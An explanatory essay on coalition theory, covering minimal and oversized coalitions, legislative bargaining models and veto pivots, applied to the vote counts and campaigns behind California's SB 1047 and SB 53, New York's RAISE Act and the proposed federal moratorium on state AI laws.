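# Minimal winning and oversized coalitions in campaigns for AI risk laws

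## Coalitions, thresholds and the campaigns for AI risk laws

Coalition theory is the part of political science that studies how legislators, parties or governments join forces to win a vote, and how many of them join. Its main question arises in practice when a campaign has almost enough votes and a new partner offers to help in exchange for a change to the bill. Whether the campaign should agree depends on whether the bill would fail without the partner, whom the change would drive away, and whether the change would weaken the bill or repair it.

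In 1962 the American political scientist William Riker argued that, under certain assumptions, players form coalitions just large enough to win, an idea known as the size principle. Real coalitions are often larger. *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe* (Improta, 2023) classified about 700 cabinets that governed 20 countries between 1945 and 2021, and found that 31 per cent were larger than necessary and 28.5 per cent were minimal. *The Formation of Oversized Coalitions in Parliamentary Democracies* (Volden and Carrubba, 2004) tested five rival theories of why politicians take in partners they don't need, using data from 24 countries. Since 2024, campaigners for and against laws on catastrophic AI risk in California, New York and the US Congress have faced the same choice about whether to take in extra partners.

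### A committee of five

Suppose a committee has five legislators, Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Ellen, each with one vote, and a bill needs three votes to pass. Three is the *winning threshold*, the number of votes a measure needs at a given stage. If only Ana, Ben and Carla vote yes, the bill passes and they form a *minimal winning coalition*, one that wins but would lose if any one member left. *Minimal winning coalitions in weighted-majority voting games* (Brams and Fishburn, 1996) uses the same test. Each of the three is also a *pivotal member*, someone whose departure turns a winning coalition into a losing one.

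If Dev joins, the coalition has four votes, and its *margin*, the number of votes it holds above the threshold, rises from zero to one. None of the original three members is pivotal any more, so Carla, for example, could leave and the bill would still pass. A winning coalition that could lose at least one member and still win is called *oversized*, or a surplus coalition. The term doesn't imply that the fourth vote is either wasteful or prudent. If Ellen joins too, the margin is two, and three members would have to leave for the bill to fail.

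Now put the practical question to this committee. The campaign has Ana and Ben, and Carla will vote yes only if the bill's penalties come down. Lower penalties would be a *concession*, a change to a measure made to gain or keep someone's support. If Ben can live with it, the campaign gets its law. If he cannot, the campaign has swapped one vote for another and still has two. (Carla's position is also weaker than it looks, because Dev or Ellen would do just as well. Ten different trios can pass the bill.)

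Suppose instead that Dev asks for the lower penalties when Ana, Ben and Carla already support the bill. It can pass without him, so he offers only a spare vote in case someone else drops out. The campaign may not gain even that, because the concession could lose it Ben's vote. It would then still have three votes, with none to spare, and a bill that its first supporters may like less than the original.

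A coalition that wins by a large enough margin can lose a member and still win. The Democratic ticket in the 2012 US presidential election won 332 electoral votes, 62 more than the 270 it needed. Pennsylvania's 20 votes were part of that total but did not decide the election, since, as Macmillan's *The Banzhaf Model* notes, the ticket would have won with 312.

### Minimal coalitions of different sizes

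A winning coalition is minimal if the departure of any member would make it lose. When everyone has one vote, all minimal winning coalitions have the same number of members. But votes are often unequal, because parties vote as blocs or a chair breaks ties, and minimal winning coalitions can then differ in size. Airiau's *Cooperative Games Lecture 8* gives an example with four players who decide by majority, with player 1 prevailing in a tie. In effect, player 1 has two votes and the threshold is three. Player 1 wins with any one of the others, while the other three can win only if they all stick together. So players 1 and 2 form a minimal winning coalition with two members, and players 2, 3 and 4 form one with three.

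Parliaments produce bigger differences. In 2009 the Scottish Parliament had 47 members from the Scottish National Party (SNP), 46 from Labour, 17 Conservatives, 16 Liberal Democrats and 2 Greens. The textbook chapter *a look at power* treats it as a weighted vote with a threshold of 65. If each party votes as a bloc, exactly six coalitions are minimal:

| Minimal winning coalition | Parties | Seats | Margin |
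|---|---|---|---|
| SNP, Labour | 2 | 93 | 28 |
| SNP, Conservatives, Liberal Democrats | 3 | 80 | 15 |
| Labour, Conservatives, Liberal Democrats | 3 | 79 | 14 |
| SNP, Conservatives, Greens | 3 | 66 | 1 |
| SNP, Liberal Democrats, Greens | 3 | 65 | 0 |
| Labour, Conservatives, Greens | 3 | 65 | 0 |

The coalition with the fewest parties has the most seats. It has 28 votes to spare but is still minimal, because either party's departure would remove far more than 28 votes. In the coalition that includes the Greens, the SNP and the Liberal Democrats, the Greens with two seats are exactly as pivotal as the SNP with 47.

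Not all scholars use the term this way. Improta counts a cabinet as minimal when it contains the smallest number of parties that can secure a majority. Read literally, that rule would admit only the SNP and Labour pairing in Scotland and class the other five coalitions as oversized. A coalition with the fewest possible members always passes the departure test, but some coalitions that pass it have more members than that. Switching to the departure test could therefore only move cabinets from Improta's oversized group into the minimal one. The two groups' shares differ by 2.5 percentage points, so a modest number of such moves would reverse their order. The departure test is the useful one for a campaign trying to keep a bill alive, because the danger for the campaign is losing a member.

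A bloc's power depends on the threshold as well as on its votes. Malkevitch's *Weighted Voting Games and Power Indices* includes an exercise with three blocs of 4, 3 and 2 votes and a varying threshold. At a threshold of 5, any two blocs win. At 6, the largest bloc needs one of the others. At 7, the two larger blocs win together, and the smallest becomes what mathematicians call a dummy, a bloc whose votes never affect the outcome. At 8, all three must agree, so the former dummy can block anything. A legislator who is dispensable at a simple-majority stage may therefore become indispensable at a stage with a higher threshold, even if the number of votes each bloc holds stays the same.

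### Four measures

Most of these campaigns concern *frontier AI bills*, which address severe risks from the most capable AI models and apply to the companies that develop them. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives California's definitions. A frontier model is one whose developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that such a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might do so by helping someone make a biological weapon, for instance, or by evading its developer's control. New York's act, as rewritten by the State Senate's *S. 8828*, has nearly the same definitions.

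California's SB 1047 (2024), by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against critical harms and hire outside auditors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom signed Wiener's narrower successor, SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, puts similar duties on large developers and, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The federal moratorium proposed in 2025 would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, a form of *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Senate voted 99–1 to strike it from President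 Trump's tax and spending bill, as Reuters reported in *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025).

### Those who vote and those who press them

A *voting coalition* consists of the officials whose formal votes or signatures pass or block a measure. A *campaign coalition* consists of the organisations, companies and public figures that press those officials to support or oppose the measure but do not vote on it. The two are easily confused, especially in California, where a bill's "sponsor" is an outside organisation that promotes it and its "author" is the legislator who carries it. The three sponsors of SB 53, for example, belonged to its campaign coalition and had no vote on the bill.

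Both coalitions appear in the committee's analysis of SB 53. The first page gives the state Senate's vote, 37–0. The last pages list more than fifty registered supporters and nine business and trade associations that either opposed the bill or would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. The staff warned that some advocates might not have caught up with the latest amendments, so the list may be out of date.

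Four types of organisation recur in these campaigns. One is AI safety groups, which are mostly nonprofits that work on severe risks from advanced AI. They include Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, two of SB 53's sponsors, and the Future of Life Institute, which also supported the bill.

Labour and consumer groups have wider agendas, including jobs, privacy and children, and often have large memberships. The California Federation of Labor Unions and Common Sense Media, which advises parents on media and technology, both supported SB 53. The bill gave labour organisations three of the fourteen seats on a body that would plan a public computing cluster. The text of the bill does not show whether those seats were offered in exchange for union support or were simply a reasonable way to staff the body.

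Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build the most capable models and would have to obey the resulting law. They do not act as a bloc; Anthropic registered its support for SB 53. Trade associations, such as TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, lobby for many companies at once, and these three wanted SB 53 changed or stopped.

An endorsement from any of these adds no votes itself, so it matters only if it changes what an official does. In the earlier committee of five, Ana and Ben are in favour and Carla is undecided. If a union's endorsement wins Carla over, it adds the deciding vote. If it impresses only Ana, who was going to vote yes anyway, it adds nothing at that stage, however many members the union has, though it could still matter if it stops her from wavering later. If Ben dislikes the union so much that he withdraws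 his support, the campaign would have done better without the endorsement.

The same goes for companies. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. That might well persuade an official who feared that the duties were unworkable, but an official who objected to any state regulation of AI would have no reason to be persuaded.

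A campaign coalition has no winning threshold, so strictly speaking it cannot be minimal or oversized. If it had fifty endorsements, nobody could say that twenty were surplus. Coalition theory therefore applies to campaigners indirectly, through the officials they can influence. The closest equivalent to a pivotal endorser is an organisation without whose support a pivotal official would change sides. Such organisations are hard to identify from outside, because officials who vote yes need not explain whose support persuaded them.

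Airiau defines a veto player as one who belongs to every winning coalition. In law-making, the term covers any person or body whose agreement is required to change the law. A governor comes close, because a vetoed bill fails unless the legislature overrides the veto, whatever the bill's margin in the two houses. SB 1047 failed this way. If a bill is sure to pass the legislature, the views of a few people the governor trusts may therefore matter more than those of dozens of others.

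The California Governor's Office announced the signing of SB 53 in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The press release quoted Wiener and the three experts who had led Newsom's working group on frontier AI, but nobody from the unions, the safety groups or Anthropic. A press release is weak evidence of why a governor signed a bill, but it does show whose approval he wanted the public to see.

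Pressure against a bill works through officials too. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a late effort to stop SB 53, which Newsom signed anyway. Other opponents were willing to bargain. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote jointly that recent amendments had improved the bill, and asked for more, including at least 60 days for a company to correct a violation. They had no votes to offer in return. They could drop their opposition, but that was worth a concession only if an official whose vote or signature the bill still needed was listening to them.

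## Riker's size principle and its assumptions

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions*, Riker applied the game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to politics and derived the size principle, which holds that coalitions will be just large enough to win. *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* (Damiani, 2026) sets out the four conditions Riker stated for the principle. His argument also depends on a fifth condition.

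The contest must be *zero-sum*, meaning that the prize is fixed and whatever the winners gain, the losers lose. The players must be rational, which for Riker meant mainly that they want to win and take the larger payoff when they can. They must be able to make *side payments*, transfers that one member offers another for joining. They must have full information about what each coalition is worth and who has joined it. The unstated condition is that members can keep others out or expel them, since otherwise wanting a smaller coalition would have no effect.

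### Five players and a prize of 100

Suppose the committee of five from the previous section has 100 units of money to divide, and any three members can decide who gets it. If the winners share equally, each gets 33.3 in a coalition of three, 25 in a coalition of four and 20 in a coalition of five. Ana, Ben and Carla would each lose 8.3 by admitting Dev. If Dev is already in, any three of the four would each gain 8.3 by dropping the fourth. Two members cannot win, so the coalition settles at three.

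The winners gain what the losers lose. An even split would give each of the five players 20, so a coalition of three gains 40 in all, 20 from each outsider. A coalition of four gains only 20, and a coalition of five gains nothing because there are no outsiders to take from.

Riker looked for this last case in American history. After the War of 1812, the Democratic-Republican Party had almost no opposition and broke into quarrelling factions. On Riker's reading, Andrew Jackson revived two-party politics after 1829 by driving out some of the party's supporters. The presidential election of 1825, which the House of Representatives decided with one vote per state, gave Riker a neater example. He credited John Quincy Adams with nine states, Jackson with seven, and William Crawford and Henry Clay with four each. Adams needed 13 of the 24. Clay, who was no longer eligible, brought him four more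 and became Secretary of State, so Adams did not need Crawford. The case fits Riker's principle well, but he chose it, so it cannot show how often coalitions behave this way.

The principle was partly an answer to Anthony Downs, whose economic theory of democracy (1957) assumed that parties try to win as many votes as possible. A Downsian leader who already had three votes would still pursue Dev and Ellen, while Riker's would stop, because gaining more votes would mean giving something up without changing the outcome. Similarly, a campaign that followed Downs would keep softening a bill until nobody objected, while one that followed Riker would stop once the bill could pass.

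Riker allowed for prizes that grow in value as members join, up to some peak. His argument then rules out only coalitions larger than the peak size. This exception matters for laws because a law may be worth more to its supporters if more people back it.

### A proposer who buys two votes

Riker's argument was largely verbal and left the bargaining vague. In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Baron and Ferejohn (1989) modeled it precisely. A member chosen at random, with each member equally likely, proposes a division of the prize. Under a *closed rule*, the others vote yes or no and cannot amend the proposal. If it fails, a proposer is again chosen at random.

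If five members are dividing a prize of 1 that loses no value with delay, each can expect 0.2 on average before anyone proposes, because all five are in the same position. A member who is offered 0.2 has no reason to hold out for another round. The proposer needs two votes besides her own, so she offers 0.2 to two colleagues, offers the others nothing and keeps 0.6. Each member's average is still 0.2, because a member has one chance in five of getting 0.6, two in five of getting 0.2 and two in five of getting nothing.

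The next table puts this beside Riker's equal shares, with the prize set at 100 again.

| Coalition size | Equal share for each member | Proposer's share if each partner costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3 | 60 |
| 4 | 25 | 40 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 |

Both columns favour a coalition of three, for different reasons. With equal shares, everyone in the coalition gets less when a fourth member joins. In the bargaining model only the proposer gets less, because the new member's share comes out of hers and her other partners each get 20 either way.

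*Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods* (Volden and Wiseman, 2007) gives the general formula. For example, if a failed vote shrinks the prize to 80 per cent of its value, a partner will accept 0.16 and the proposer keeps 0.68. The result assumes that members behave the same way whenever they face the same situation. If they could punish one another for past votes, many other divisions would be possible.

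An *open rule* can give the proposer a reason to win over more colleagues than she needs to pass her proposal. After the first proposal, a randomly chosen member can either call a vote or offer an amendment, and a member who gets nothing from the proposal will amend it. If the proposer has given a share to two of her four colleagues, there is an even chance that the next speaker is one of the other two. Giving a share to a third colleague cuts that risk to one in four, and including all four removes it.

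Whether that protection is worthwhile depends on how much of the prize would be lost to delay. In Volden and Wiseman's calculations for five members who care mainly about projects for their own districts, the coalition stays at three if at least 60 per cent of the prize survives a delay. It grows to four if 40 per cent survives, and to five if only 20 per cent does. In the last case the proposer keeps about 56 per cent of the prize and gives each colleague about 11 per cent. SB 53's text changed as it moved through the legislature, so the open rule is the closer comparison for bills like it. A sponsor near the end of a session, with little time to recover from a hostile amendment, would have more reason to satisfy people whose votes the bill doesn't need.

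The mathematics of open-rule bargaining is less settled. Britz and Gersbach (2018), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, found that delays tend to be longer and shares less equal than Baron and Ferejohn predicted. They also found that a proposer typically makes attractive offers to some colleagues and accepts the risk that someone else will amend the proposal.

In *Bargaining in Legislatures* (2002), Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer tested the closed and open rules on groups of five people dividing $25. Each failed round or amendment cut the money by a fifth, and at that rate the model predicts coalitions of three under either rule. At first, people offered something to nearly everyone. By the last five of fifteen elections, 65 per cent of closed-rule proposals gave two members almost nothing, compared with 4 per cent of open-rule proposals. Larger coalitions remained normal under the open rule.

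Players moved towards Riker's prediction as they gained experience, but only when nobody could amend proposals. In accepted closed-rule proposals, proposers kept $8.30 on average, about half the $17 the formula predicts. Some of that generosity was prudent, because people rejected about three in ten offers between $4 and $5, even though the formula predicts that a partner will accept $4. They rejected every offer below $4, as predicted.

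### Paying to stay in

The first serious attack on the size principle came from within game theory. Butterworth (1971), in *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*, asked how a member facing expulsion might respond. Damiani describes the example, another five-player zero-sum game, in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*.

A coalition of four gains 20 in total, and the outsider loses 20. A coalition of three gains 30, and the two outsiders lose 15 each. Suppose four players have joined and hold 5 each. Any three could expel the fourth and have 10 each, leaving him at −15. But if he gives each of them 6 to let him stay, they end with 11 each and he ends with −13. All four prefer this to the expulsion, so the coalition stays at four.

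The money for this deal comes from the fifth player, who loses 20 as the only outsider but 15 if someone else is outside too. The same deal doesn't work when players simply divide 100, because an outsider gets nothing whether or not anyone else is outside, and if three members insist on 33.3 each, nothing remains for a fourth.

Frohlich (1975) generalized this in *The Instability of Minimum Winning Coalitions*. Riker's conclusion holds only when the players outside a minimum winning coalition have no incentive to combine with one another. The division of 100 meets that condition, but politics often looks more like Butterworth's game, which doesn't, because losing legislators can usually do more together than apart.

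Riker replied in 1971 that payments of 11 to each of three players imply that a three-player coalition is worth 33, although the rules of the game set its value at 30. This is only partly convincing, because the three receive the 33 from a coalition of four, whose fourth member pays heavily to belong.

McKelvey and Smith offered a better defence in an unpublished 1975 paper. They required that no group inside a coalition could do better by breaking away. Butterworth's four players fail this test. Players 1, 2 and 4 hold 11, 11 and −13, a total of 9, but they could take 30 by expelling player 3. Instead of bribing three people, player 4 could offer 12 each to players 1 and 2 and keep 6 for himself.

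Player 3 would then have the same reason to buy his way back in, so the smaller coalition is hardly safe. Shepsle (1974) concluded that some forces push coalitions towards the minimum size but do not keep them there. He also found a gap in Riker's reasoning. The solution concept Riker took from von Neumann and Morgenstern permits coalitions of three, four or five in this game, so it does not determine the size. Shepsle added a test in which one member may object to another's share and the other must be able to answer the objection. In the five-player game, the only outcomes that passed had three winners sharing the gains equally and two losers sharing the losses. This result favours Riker, but it depends on the added test.

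The two sides ended up closer than the dispute suggests, because both allow a coalition to have surplus members, provided that those members gain nothing by belonging. Butterworth wanted to replace the size principle with a limit on how many members profit, leaving the total membership open. McKelvey and Smith proved that, in games where a coalition simply wins or loses, a winning coalition that passes their test is either minimal or contains members who would do just as well outside it. A campaign applying these results should therefore count the members who gain by belonging, who may be far fewer than the people who vote yes.

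### Votes and cabinets

In *Hollow Victory*, Hardin (1976) found that roll calls in the US House of Representatives overwhelmingly violate the size principle, and argued that Riker's proof works only for a very restricted class of games. A defender of the principle can accept the finding and reply, as Hardin himself concluded, that the House was playing some other game. That reply preserves the principle's logic but makes it less useful, since a principle whose conditions rarely hold predicts little about Congress.

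Roll calls are a somewhat unfair test, however, because they don't distinguish a member who won a concession from one who liked the bill anyway. The California Senate's 37–0 vote for SB 53, for example, doesn't show how many senators asked for concessions.

Cabinets are a fairer test, because a ministry that goes to one party cannot go to another. The principle does poorly there too. Laver, de Marchi and Mutlu, in *Bargaining in n-party legislatures over government formation*, report that only 143 of 329 governments in a widely used dataset were minimum winning coalitions. They also found no sign of the large bonus that Baron and Ferejohn's model gives the proposer. With three parties, the model predicts that the party forming the government takes two thirds of the ministries and its partner one third, but parties received ministries roughly in proportion to the seats they contributed. The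 model explains why a proposer would avoid unnecessary partners, but these figures are a reason to doubt that coalition leaders have that much power over the terms.

### Side payments, information and control

Riker defined side payments broadly, to include promises about policy and future decisions, and even threats of reprisal. Martin Shubik, the game theorist who refereed the manuscript, objected that a threat is part of a player's strategy, not a payment.

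A bigger difficulty arises when a campaign wins a member over by changing the bill instead of giving money. Ana can give Dev 10 units of money out of her own share without affecting Ben. If the campaign lowers the bill's penalties to please Dev, it lowers them for Ben too, who may have wanted them high. As Damiani relates, McKelvey and colleagues showed that when players care about policy positions, a single number sometimes cannot express what a coalition is worth. The members then have no single total to divide, and a concession can be a bigger sacrifice than it appears, because the other members make it too.

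Readers doubted the information premise first. Riker expected leaders to recruit more supporters than they needed when they were unsure of their votes. That is sensible, but it makes the principle hard to refute, because one can always explain an oversized coalition by saying that its leaders were uncertain.

Riker tested the principle by watching what leaders do when they know they have too many members. The principle gains support if they try hard to shed some and fails if they don't. This test hardly applies to a campaign for a bill, because the campaign can't expel a legislator who wants to vote yes and can only refuse to offer anything in return for the vote.

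Riker's assumption of rationality holds up better than his other premises. He thought it enough that political institutions reward politicians who calculate, as markets reward profitable firms, even if not every politician does so. The laboratory results partly fit that view, because players learned to leave people out of their coalitions. But legislators may care about the policy as well as winning, which can affect their choice of partners.

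### Neighbours in policy

Robert Axelrod argued in 1970 that parties form coalitions with their neighbours on a policy scale. He predicted *minimal connected winning coalitions*, in which the departure of any member would either end the majority or leave a gap between the remaining members. Such a coalition can therefore include a party whose votes it does not need.

Imagine four parties in a nine-seat legislature, ordered from the strictest view of AI regulation to the loosest, with 3, 1, 3 and 2 seats. Five votes win. The first and third parties have six between them, so they don't need the second party's single vote. But any compromise between them is likely to fall near the second party's position. Including it costs almost nothing, since it already likes roughly what they would agree on, and leaving it out would mean asking it to oppose a policy it prefers. All three parties stay in,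 with seven votes. (The third and fourth parties could also form a connected coalition, with exactly five.)

Riker misses this because in his game every extra member takes a share. In Axelrod's, the disadvantage of adding a member depends on that member's views. Abram de Swaan made the related argument in 1973 that parties seek the coalition with the smallest range of views. In the example above, adding the second party leaves the range unchanged.

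Bui (2011), in *Elections, Legislative Outcomes, Coalition Formation and Government Stability*, cites a finding that size and ideology together predict coalitions considerably better than either does alone. In David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks's (1988) model, however, three parties bargain over policy and the benefits of office together, and the largest and smallest parties govern, whatever their policy positions. Bui objects that this result follows from the fixed order in which the model lets parties make offers.

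Axelrod's argument implies that a campaign can assess any surplus supporter by whether the bill would have to change to satisfy them. A legislator whose position falls between those of two existing supporters may need no concession, but one whose position falls outside the whole coalition's range will probably want changes, and supporters at the other end of that range may object.

### Whether a frontier AI bill is a fixed prize

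Suppose a frontier AI bill lowers the risk of a catastrophe. Everyone affected benefits, including people who opposed the bill, and one person's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's. Economists call this a *public good*. The arithmetic of the 100 units then no longer applies, because Dev can join without taking anything from Ana, Ben and Carla, and their gain isn't taken from Ellen, who is safer too.

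Many critics would reject the supposition, and may think that the bill would burden developers and prevent nothing. If they are right, developers lose and nobody gains. Neither they nor the bill's supporters describe the zero-sum contest that Riker assumes, in which gains and losses cancel. A dispute over preemption comes closer, at least as a contest for authority, because the states lose any power to regulate AI that Congress reserves to itself.

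Even a contest for authority need not be zero-sum in the technical sense. *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* points out that payoffs in game theory measure how much each player values an outcome. A transfer of money or power can therefore leave the players better off overall. For example, a seat on an advisory body may be worth a lot to a union and little to the safety group that gives it up.

Volden and Wiseman show that when legislators divide a budget between a public good and projects for single districts, coalition size depends on how much members value each. With five members and a closed rule, assume that a failed vote reduces the budget's value by a fifth. If members value a dollar for their own district less than a dollar for the public good, the proposer spends everything on the public good and all five vote yes. If they value it more than about 2.06 times as much, the proposer uses district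 projects to win two other votes, forming a minimal winning coalition of three.

Between those points, the proposer puts enough into the public good to win all five votes and spends the rest on her own district. The public good gets about 62 per cent of the budget if a district dollar is worth twice a public dollar, but only about 49 per cent if it is worth 1.2 times as much. The share falls even though members care relatively more about the public good, because they are more reluctant to vote the package down and the proposer can therefore take more for herself. By analogy, a legislator whose colleagues badly want an AI law may be able to attach provisions that only she wants and still win a unanimous vote.

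The public-good argument applies to the bill's effects, but most of what a campaign can trade is limited. A bill can set only one maximum penalty, so it cannot satisfy both a supporter who wants a lower one and a supporter who wants a higher one. The seats that SB 53 reserved for labour organisations could not go to any other group. Credit is limited too, because an author who shares a signing ceremony with ten colleagues gets less attention than one who appears alone. Agenda time is also limited, since each new demand needs drafting and perhaps another hearing while other bills wait.

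Suppose the law would be worth 10 to each of Ana, Ben and Carla, who have the votes to pass it. If Dev votes yes and asks for nothing, the law is still worth 10 to each of them, so they have no reason to turn him away. If he wants a narrower reporting duty that would reduce the value to 8 each, they would lose a total of 6 for a vote they don't need. But if he instead proposes an amendment that fixes a defect and raises the value to 11 each, they should accept it even if he votes no.

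Riker's logic therefore still applies to what a campaign trades for votes. A campaign has no general reason to keep its coalition small, but it should not give up something in limited supply for a vote beyond the number needed to win unless that vote serves another purpose, such as insuring against defection or discouraging a rival lobby.

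## How many votes a frontier AI bill needs

Whether a vote is surplus depends on the stage the bill has reached. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev pass a bill in the committee of five, and the governor then vetoes it. An override takes two-thirds of the members, or four of the five. The campaign now needs Dev's vote, but he may no longer be willing to help if it refused his request for lower penalties when three votes were enough.

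### Veto players and pivots

The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory of law-making on obstacles of this kind in *Veto Players* (2002). A constitution creates some veto players, such as a second chamber or a president. Others are parties that a government needs for its majority. All of them must prefer a new law to the *status quo*, and Tsebelis calls the set of policies that pass this test the *winset*. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset but never enlarge it. The winset stays the same if the new player's views lie between those of existing players, much as Axelrod's parties could include a neighbour with little difficulty.

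Suppose the strictness of an AI law runs from 0, meaning no law, to 10, and everyone judges a bill only by how far it is from the strictness they would choose. No law is in place now. The pivotal legislator in each chamber would choose 4, and so prefers any bill below 8 to no law. The governor would choose 2, and so prefers only bills below 4 to no law. A bill at 7 therefore passes both chambers, and the governor vetoes it.

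Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) applies similar reasoning to the US Congress, where some stages require more than a majority. If 100 senators are lined up from strictest to loosest, the first wants 9.9, the second 9.8, and so on down to 0. A bill that needs 51 votes must satisfy the 51st senator, who would choose 4.9 and so accepts anything up to 9.8. If opponents can prevent a vote unless 60 senators agree to hold one, the bill must satisfy the 60th, the *filibuster pivot*, who accepts up to 8. If the president opposes the bill, it must satisfy the 67th, the *veto-override pivot*, who accepts only up to 6.6.

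A bill at 7 would win 65 senators, five more than it needs to get past a filibuster and two fewer than it needs to survive a veto. If the president would choose 2, the sponsors can weaken the bill to 6.6, which wins the two senators they still need, or to 4, the most the president would accept. The sponsors would concede less by winning over the senators, provided that the House has a similar spread of views and an override is realistic.

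The pivots also protect existing laws. If the law were already at 5, the 49 senators who want something stricter could filibuster any attempt to loosen it, but they would be too few to tighten it over the president's veto. Krehbiel calls the range in which nobody can change the law the *gridlock interval*, which runs from 3.3 to 5.9 in this example.

Krehbiel also pointed out that Congress usually passes important laws with large majorities from both parties. His theory explains some of the oversized House votes that Hardin counted against Riker. A bill drafted to win 60 senators will often attract far more than half of the representatives, even if nobody made concessions for the extra votes.

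### From committee to override

In California, New York and Washington a bill goes through the same main stages, but the thresholds differ.

| Stage | California | New York | US Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| Floor, lower house | 41 of 80 | 76 of 150 | 218 of 435 |
| Floor, upper house | 21 of 40 | 32 of 63 | 60 of 100 to end debate, then 51 |
| Executive | Governor | Governor | President |
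| Override | 54 of 80 and 27 of 40 | 100 of 150 and 42 of 63 | 290 of 435 and 67 of 100 |

A bill can start in either house and must pass both with identical wording. Overriding a veto in Congress takes two-thirds of the members who vote. The last row gives the number needed if every member votes, and absences lower it. In the two states, the fraction applies to the whole membership, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

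Committee votes on the California bills were lopsided. Six committees approved SB 1047, the closest by 11–3, and SB 53 never received more than one no vote in any committee. But these counts are little help in judging who could have stopped either bill, because both spent time on the *suspense file*, where the appropriations committees hold costly bills before deciding on them in bulk. A bill left there dies without a recorded vote, so at that stage the chair and the legislative leaders may matter more than any ordinary member.

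The floor votes are easier to compare with the thresholds. The counts below come from the legislature's action histories, which FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and LegiScan's *CA SB53* reproduce. Press counts sometimes differ, partly because Assembly members may add or change a vote after the roll call if that doesn't change the outcome.

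| Floor vote | Yes–no | Margin over passage | Compared with an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Senate, May 2024 | 32–1 | +11 | +5 |
| SB 1047, Assembly, August 2024 | 48–16 | +7 | −6 |
| SB 1047, Senate again, August 2024 | 30–9 | +9 | +3 |
| SB 53, Senate, May 2025 | 37–0 | +16 | +10 |
| SB 53, Assembly, September 2025 | 59–7 | +18 | +5 |
| SB 53, Senate again, September 2025 | 29–8 | +8 | +2 |

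The Senate voted twice on each bill because the Assembly had amended it. Opposition grew between the two votes, from one senator to nine on SB 1047 and from none to eight on SB 53. The first vote on SB 53, which passed 37–0, is an especially poor guide to support for the final bill because Wiener had not yet added the duty on large developers to publish safety frameworks. In April 2025, before that vote, a Senate committee had recommended the bill for the consent calendar, the list for uncontroversial measures.

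SB 1047 was oversized at every floor vote and still too small for an override, because the Assembly fell six votes short of 54. The Senate's three spare votes could not help, since each house must reach two-thirds separately. FastDemocracy lists 15 Assembly members as not voting, and if six of them had joined the 48, the bill would have reached the override threshold in both houses. (Some of the 15 may have been absent for reasons unconnected with the bill. Others may have preferred not to oppose it openly.)

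### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, a month after the last vote. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

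The legislature's staff had seen the same cost threshold as a strength. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), argued that the bill's requirements were not onerous, partly because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The bill would have required nothing of most developers. Newsom objected that the threshold exempted dangerous small models along with small companies.

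Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 left campaigners unable to tell whether a stricter or a milder bill would win him over. Covering smaller models, as his objections implied, would have widened the bill, while exempting low-risk uses of large models would have narrowed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selected models by the computing power used to train them, so that feature alone cannot have been decisive. On a charitable reading, he thought a crude threshold does less harm when developers' duties are mostly to publish plans and report incidents.

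The legislature did not try to override the veto, which FastDemocracy lists as awaiting consideration, with no later vote. Democrats held more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses in 2024, so they could have overridden any veto without Republican votes. But California's legislature has not overridden a governor since around 1980, during Jerry Brown's first period in office.

Legislators who vote for a bill may not vote to override a veto of it. When an Assembly member votes yes in August, the governor has not yet taken a public position and may sign. A vote to override in October openly defies the leader of the member's own party, who may have hundreds of other bills to sign or veto every autumn, including some of the member's bills. Krehbiel's model leaves this out because its legislators care only about policy. An override in California takes at least 54 votes in the Assembly and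 27 in the Senate, but a campaign with 60 Assembly votes for its bill might find that far fewer of those members would vote to override.

SB 53 cleared the override threshold in both houses, by five votes and by two, and Newsom signed it. No governor in four decades had had much reason to fear an override, and the bill had changed greatly since SB 1047. Newsom more plausibly signed because he found the new text acceptable than because the margins frightened him, so SB 53 is not a good argument for collecting surplus votes.

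### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, in June 2025. About 120 of the 150 Assembly members and nearly all of the 63 senators voted for it, well above the 100 and 42 votes needed to override a veto. If those majorities had held, they could have overridden a veto by Governor Hochul, but she still obtained a near-complete rewrite of the bill.

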